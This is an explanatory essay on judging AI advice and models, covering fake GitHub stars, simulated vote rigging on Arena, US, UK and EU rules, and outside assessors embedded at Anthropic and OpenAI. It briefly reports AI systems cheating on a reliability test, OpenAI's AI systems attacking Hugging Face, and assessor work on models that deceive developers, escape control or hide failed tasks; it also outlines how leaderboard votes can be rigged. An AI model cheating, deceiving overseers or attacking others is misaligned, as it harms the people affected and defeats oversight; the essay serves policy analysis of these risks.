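Popularity is a fair guide for tasks that depend on taste, such as writing a wedding toast, but tastes differ enough that trying two or three models is worthwhile.

Popularity is also enough when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday party can ignore the bad ones, and a programmer can run a short script on test data to see whether it works. Comparing models for an hour would waste more time than the mistakes it prevented. This does not apply to mistakes that seem harmless only because nobody has noticed them yet, such as a wrong figure in a tax return.

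For more serious work, a popular ranking can help to make a shortlist. Testing all 427 models listed on Arena on 30 cases each would mean marking 12,810 answers, compared with 150 for five models. Votes track capability fairly well across the whole list, so the top of the ranking is a reasonable place to start. The shortlist should also include one or two models that did well on a relevant reliability test, because they may not rank near the top. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's test, is outside Arena's top ten for text.

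## What regulators can require and measure

A regulator with legal powers can investigate how many of a tipster's followers are fake and require an AI developer to disclose the tests its model did badly on. Users can't do either, although they can test a model on their own work. A regulator can also use popularity to estimate how many people an unreliable advisor could mislead.

### Bought stars and rigged votes

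Programmers share code on GitHub, where users can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding stars that someone probably paid for. The tool looks for accounts that have done almost nothing except give stars, and for groups of accounts that star the same projects at about the same time.

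One project had 111 stars, of which He and colleagues suspect at least 109 were fake. Its description suggested a blockchain application, but the code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. Someone, presumably a victim, had posted a warning on the project's page, so a user who read past the star count could have avoided the theft. The researchers also found that fake stars attract real attention for less than two months, which is long enough for a thief, though it may disappoint an honest business.

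Fake endorsements weaken a popularity signal even if most people don't cheat. Suppose 30% of good projects and 10% of poor ones earn 100 stars honestly, a likelihood ratio of 3. If one in five of the remaining poor projects buys enough stars to reach 100, 28% of poor projects have 100 stars and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

Arena's blind votes are harder to fake, but models answer in recognisable ways, and an attacker who can identify a model can vote for it every time. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking in an offline copy of Arena that had no defences.

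*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that only hundreds of rigged votes were needed to raise a model's rank in a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes for 129 models. If all the models appeared equally often, each would be in fewer than 2% of comparisons, so an attacker who waited for one model to appear would waste most of their effort. The more efficient attacks also rig votes between other models, which can change the target's rank because the Bradley–Terry model links all the scores.

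New models are the easiest to promote with fake votes because they have fewer votes overall. A model with 4,000 votes would gain ten points from about 125 fake wins over equally strong opponents, while a model with 84,000 votes would need about 2,500.

These simulations show that an arena without good defences is vulnerable, not that anyone has rigged Arena's ranking. Some of the researchers worked with Arena's developers on defences, including logins and checks to keep out bots, which make an attack more expensive. The vote-rigging study also tested several defences and concluded that arenas need stronger ones. A regulator could ask an arena's operator how it finds suspicious votes and how many it removes, and keep the methods confidential so that attackers cannot adapt to them.

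### The US ban on fake followers

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Devumi, a company that sold fake followers, views and likes. Devumi's customers included investment professionals and law firm partners who wanted to look more credible to potential clients.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by insiders and some ways of suppressing bad reviews. It also bans selling or buying fake "indicators of social media influence". According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators*, this ban applies if the seller or buyer knew or should have known that the indicator was fake, and someone could use it to materially misrepresent their importance for a commercial purpose. A tipster who buys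 50,000 fake followers to sell more subscriptions would break the rule, but someone who buys them to impress friends probably would not.

The rule took effect in October 2024. The maximum penalty that year was $51,744 for each violating review or testimonial, according to Fenwick's *The FTC Cracks Down on Fake Reviews with New Rule*. At that rate, 500 fake reviews could in theory cost a company almost $26 million. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations, though such letters don't establish that a company broke the rule.

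The rule may not reach the popularity signals that matter most in AI. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the rule broadly defines the indicators it covers as "any metrics used by the public" to assess social media influence. GitHub stars might qualify because they resemble likes. Arena votes are a harder case because they measure how people rate answers, not social media influence. The FTC could still treat rigged votes as an ordinary deceptive practice, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence on that basis.

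Removing fake followers also leaves the real ones who chose badly. On StockTwits, skilled influencers had fewer followers than other influencers, and nothing in that study suggests bought accounts were the reason. A ban on fake followers can restore whatever information a follower count originally held, which may be very little.

### How finance regulates claims by advisors

Financial regulators have dealt for decades with advisors who advertise only their successes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its current marketing rule in 2020. Registered investment advisers who advertise performance must generally show returns for the past one, five and ten years, or since the portfolio began if it is newer. They must show returns after fees at least as prominently as returns before fees. An adviser who advertises the results of a few selected investments must also provide or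 offer the results of the whole portfolio.

The SEC banned client testimonials from 1961 until this rule. Advisers can now use them, but must disclose whether the speaker is a client, whether the adviser paid for the statement and any important conflicts of interest. An adviser who advertises a rating must state who produced it, when, what period it covers and whether the adviser paid in connection with it. The adviser must also have reason to believe that any survey behind the rating made it equally easy to give favorable and unfavorable answers.

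A 2023 case shows why standard periods matter. The SEC charged Titan Global Capital Management, which sold investments through an app, over an advertised return of up to 2,700% a year on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan based the figure on three weeks of results from a hypothetical account. A three-week gain of about 21% becomes 2,700% if it continues at the same rate for a year. Titan paid more than $1 million to settle.

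This rule does not cover most stock influencers, because they are not registered advisers. In the UK, anyone who promotes an investment in the course of business, however large their audience, must generally be authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or have an authorised firm approve the promotion. Breaking this law is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. In May 2024 the FCA charged nine people over an unauthorised trading scheme. They included reality television stars accused of promoting it to their Instagram followers. In June 2025 the FCA led a week of action with regulators in other countries, which included three arrests in the UK.

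The UK also requires firms that sell contracts for difference, a risky way to bet on price movements, to state what percentage of their retail customers' accounts lost money over the previous 12 months. The figure covers every account that traded during that time, so a firm can't improve it by leaving out customers who lost money and stopped trading.

#### What would transfer to AI

| Rule in finance | Claim it makes harder | Possible equivalent for AI |
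|---|---|---|
| Show returns over standard periods | A few lucky weeks | Publish results on the same tests, at stated settings, for every released version |
| Provide the whole portfolio's results | A selection of winners | List every version tested in an arena and its score |
| Show returns after fees as prominently | Gains without the costs | Show the share of wrong answers beside the share of right ones |
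| Disclose the source, date and funding of a rating | An award the adviser paid for | State the model version, date and payments behind an advertised rank |
| State how many customers lost money | Results that few customers get | Estimate how many claims are false in ordinary use |

Requiring complete records would also work well for AI leaderboards. If developers had to list every version they tested, buyers could allow for the fact that an advertised score may be the best of many. A rule that also required the advertised score to come from the released version would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick.

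Payments should also be easy to disclose. Arena earns money from companies it ranks, and a developer that advertises its rank could state how much it paid Arena that year. Readers would then know about the conflict of interest, though it might not change their minds.

Standard periods are harder to apply to AI models, because a fund may have a ten-year record while a developer may replace a model within months or even days. There is also an agreed method for calculating a fund's return, but a model's accuracy depends on the questions it is asked, so a regulator would need an outside body to choose the questions, keep them private and change them regularly. Arena's fact-check shows that false claims in everyday conversations can at least be measured, though its AI checkers would need an independent audit before a regulator could rely on the figures.

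### Accuracy claims for AI

The FTC already acts against some claims about AI without an AI-specific law. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, close to a coin toss. Workado had said it used a wide range of material to develop the tool, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had only been trained to work well on academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

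The FTC's case against DoNotPay is closer to the example of the tenant with a question about a lease. DoNotPay sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Both cases depended on what the companies had advertised. A developer that promises no particular accuracy gives the FTC much less to test. If it instead advertises that its model ranks first on Arena, the claim may be true, but customers can still draw a mistaken conclusion about accuracy.

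The EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it, with the relevant measures, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no general minimum. A company that buys a hiring system will see its accuracy figure, but rejected applicants may not.

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a tenant's question is not normally high-risk under the Act, even if the tenant relies on the answer in a dispute. The accuracy duty will therefore leave out much of the advice people get from AI.

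### User numbers as a measure of exposure

A large following increases the harm a bad advisor can do, though it does not make an advisor better. Suppose chatbot A has 100 million users and answers 2% of legal questions falsely, while chatbot B has one million users and answers 10% falsely. If each user asks one legal question a year, A gives two million false answers and B gives 100,000. A regulator that can inspect only one should probably choose A, even though users should prefer A to B.

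The EU's AI Act uses popularity as one factor in deciding which general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning that they could cause serious harm on a large scale. Developers of these models have extra duties: they must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate smaller models, based partly on their reach. It considers how many registered end users a model has, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

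The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, has a clearer threshold for extra duties. They can apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine". According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being.

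Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI will have to arrange independent audits, publish a record of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. These requirements could help outsiders check how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources, which ordinary users seldom do.

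The designation's effect on conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web is less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people experience ChatGPT through its chat interface, and that the Commission designated the service without separating its functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, a tenant's question might fall under the strictest rules only when ChatGPT searches the web for the answer.

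User counts can miss exposure as well. Someone may use a model through a bank's app without appearing in the developer's figures, and nobody can reliably count the people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. A small service can also be dangerous if it gives medical advice to people who are very ill. Thresholds are a reasonable way to decide where to start inspecting, but a regulator also needs to be able to investigate smaller services after complaints.

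### Testers inside AI companies

Once regulators know which systems reach the most people, someone has to test those systems. Government institutes such as the UK's AISI do some of the testing. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began admitting *embedded assessors*, outside experts who work inside a company and use some of its internal systems.

Tests run only on the finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before the public can, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model.

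The arrangements differ a good deal:

| Tester | Access | Publication and redaction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | What developers agree to share | Publishes its own findings | UK government |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions in set categories | Donors, though AI companies provide free use of their models |
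| Accenture at Anthropic | Staff inside the company, testing its newest models and safeguards | No common standard for what it must report | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and nothing on internal-only models can appear | Takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |

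Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot suppress conclusions just because it dislikes them, but it decides whether evidence falls into the categories it can redact.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Its staff will see the models' raw reasoning and many records of past tests. They can ask for more and will publicly report what OpenAI refuses.

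Critics have focused on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

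Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's promise.

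The other two organisations at OpenAI are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and it provides weaker public oversight than a report that OpenAI does not control.

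Most of these assessors study whether models deceive their developers or escape their control. That work is relevant to an agent that hides a failed task, but a model could show no sign of such behaviour and still often give wrong answers about tenancy law. Regulators who care about everyday advice would need to ask for different tests.

#### How much redaction matters

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what the terms can mean in practice. The nonprofit was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

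An earlier exercise needed much less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it. The later assessment examined how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, and competitors would presumably find that information more useful.

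If assessors cannot publish important evidence, they could show it to a regulator. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee belongs to the organisation under review. A government body could receive the same findings under a duty of confidentiality. It could then act on the evidence, even though the public could not check it.

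#### Capture

An assessor who depends on a company may judge it leniently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist.

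If Accenture received the full $1 billion from Anthropic, the payments would average $200 million a year, well under 1% of the firm's revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but the managers responsible for it might still be reluctant to lose it.

Although METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not independent. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR has disclosed, and it uses valuable free access to their models. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank has to admit government examiners.

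The concern about revocable access is hard to address without a law. An assessor that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even if the company never makes a threat. METR's conduct so far is some evidence against serious capture. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company used in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second finding.

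In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more general reply that if assessors publish their methods and as much evidence as possible, other scientists can judge whether the investigation was competent, and a company gains less from choosing a friendly assessor. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. This is a good answer when the evidence is public, but it is weaker for a report like METR's on Anthropic's research, where readers could not see most of the evidence that mattered.

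The DSA's auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but their fees cannot depend on the result, they cannot have sold the company certain related services in the previous year, and they can audit the same company for at most ten years in a row. Similar rules for AI assessors would reduce the conflict of interest but not end it. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded assessors, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

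#### Cost and delay

Good testing is expensive. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit but much less than Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend. Testing an agent costs more than testing a model alone, because the software around the model also affects how well the agent works. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that better software could let a weak model outperform a stronger one.

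A small developer could not pay for a team of embedded assessors, and requiring one might leave the market to the largest companies. A regulator could reasonably reserve the most expensive inspections for systems with many millions of users or unusually dangerous abilities, and ask smaller developers for a short, standard test.

Companies may object that outside testing would delay a release, and users may get a report on a model the developer has already replaced. Apollo Research's pilot lasts four months, while OpenAI once replaced a model within a week. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

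Embedded assessors can avoid some of this by starting work while a model is still in training, so that its release does not have to wait for them to start. Their findings about training methods and monitoring may also remain useful for the next version, if the company keeps the same methods. A measured error rate goes out of date faster, so a regulator would do better to require a short, repeatable test of it with every release than a long investigation once a year.
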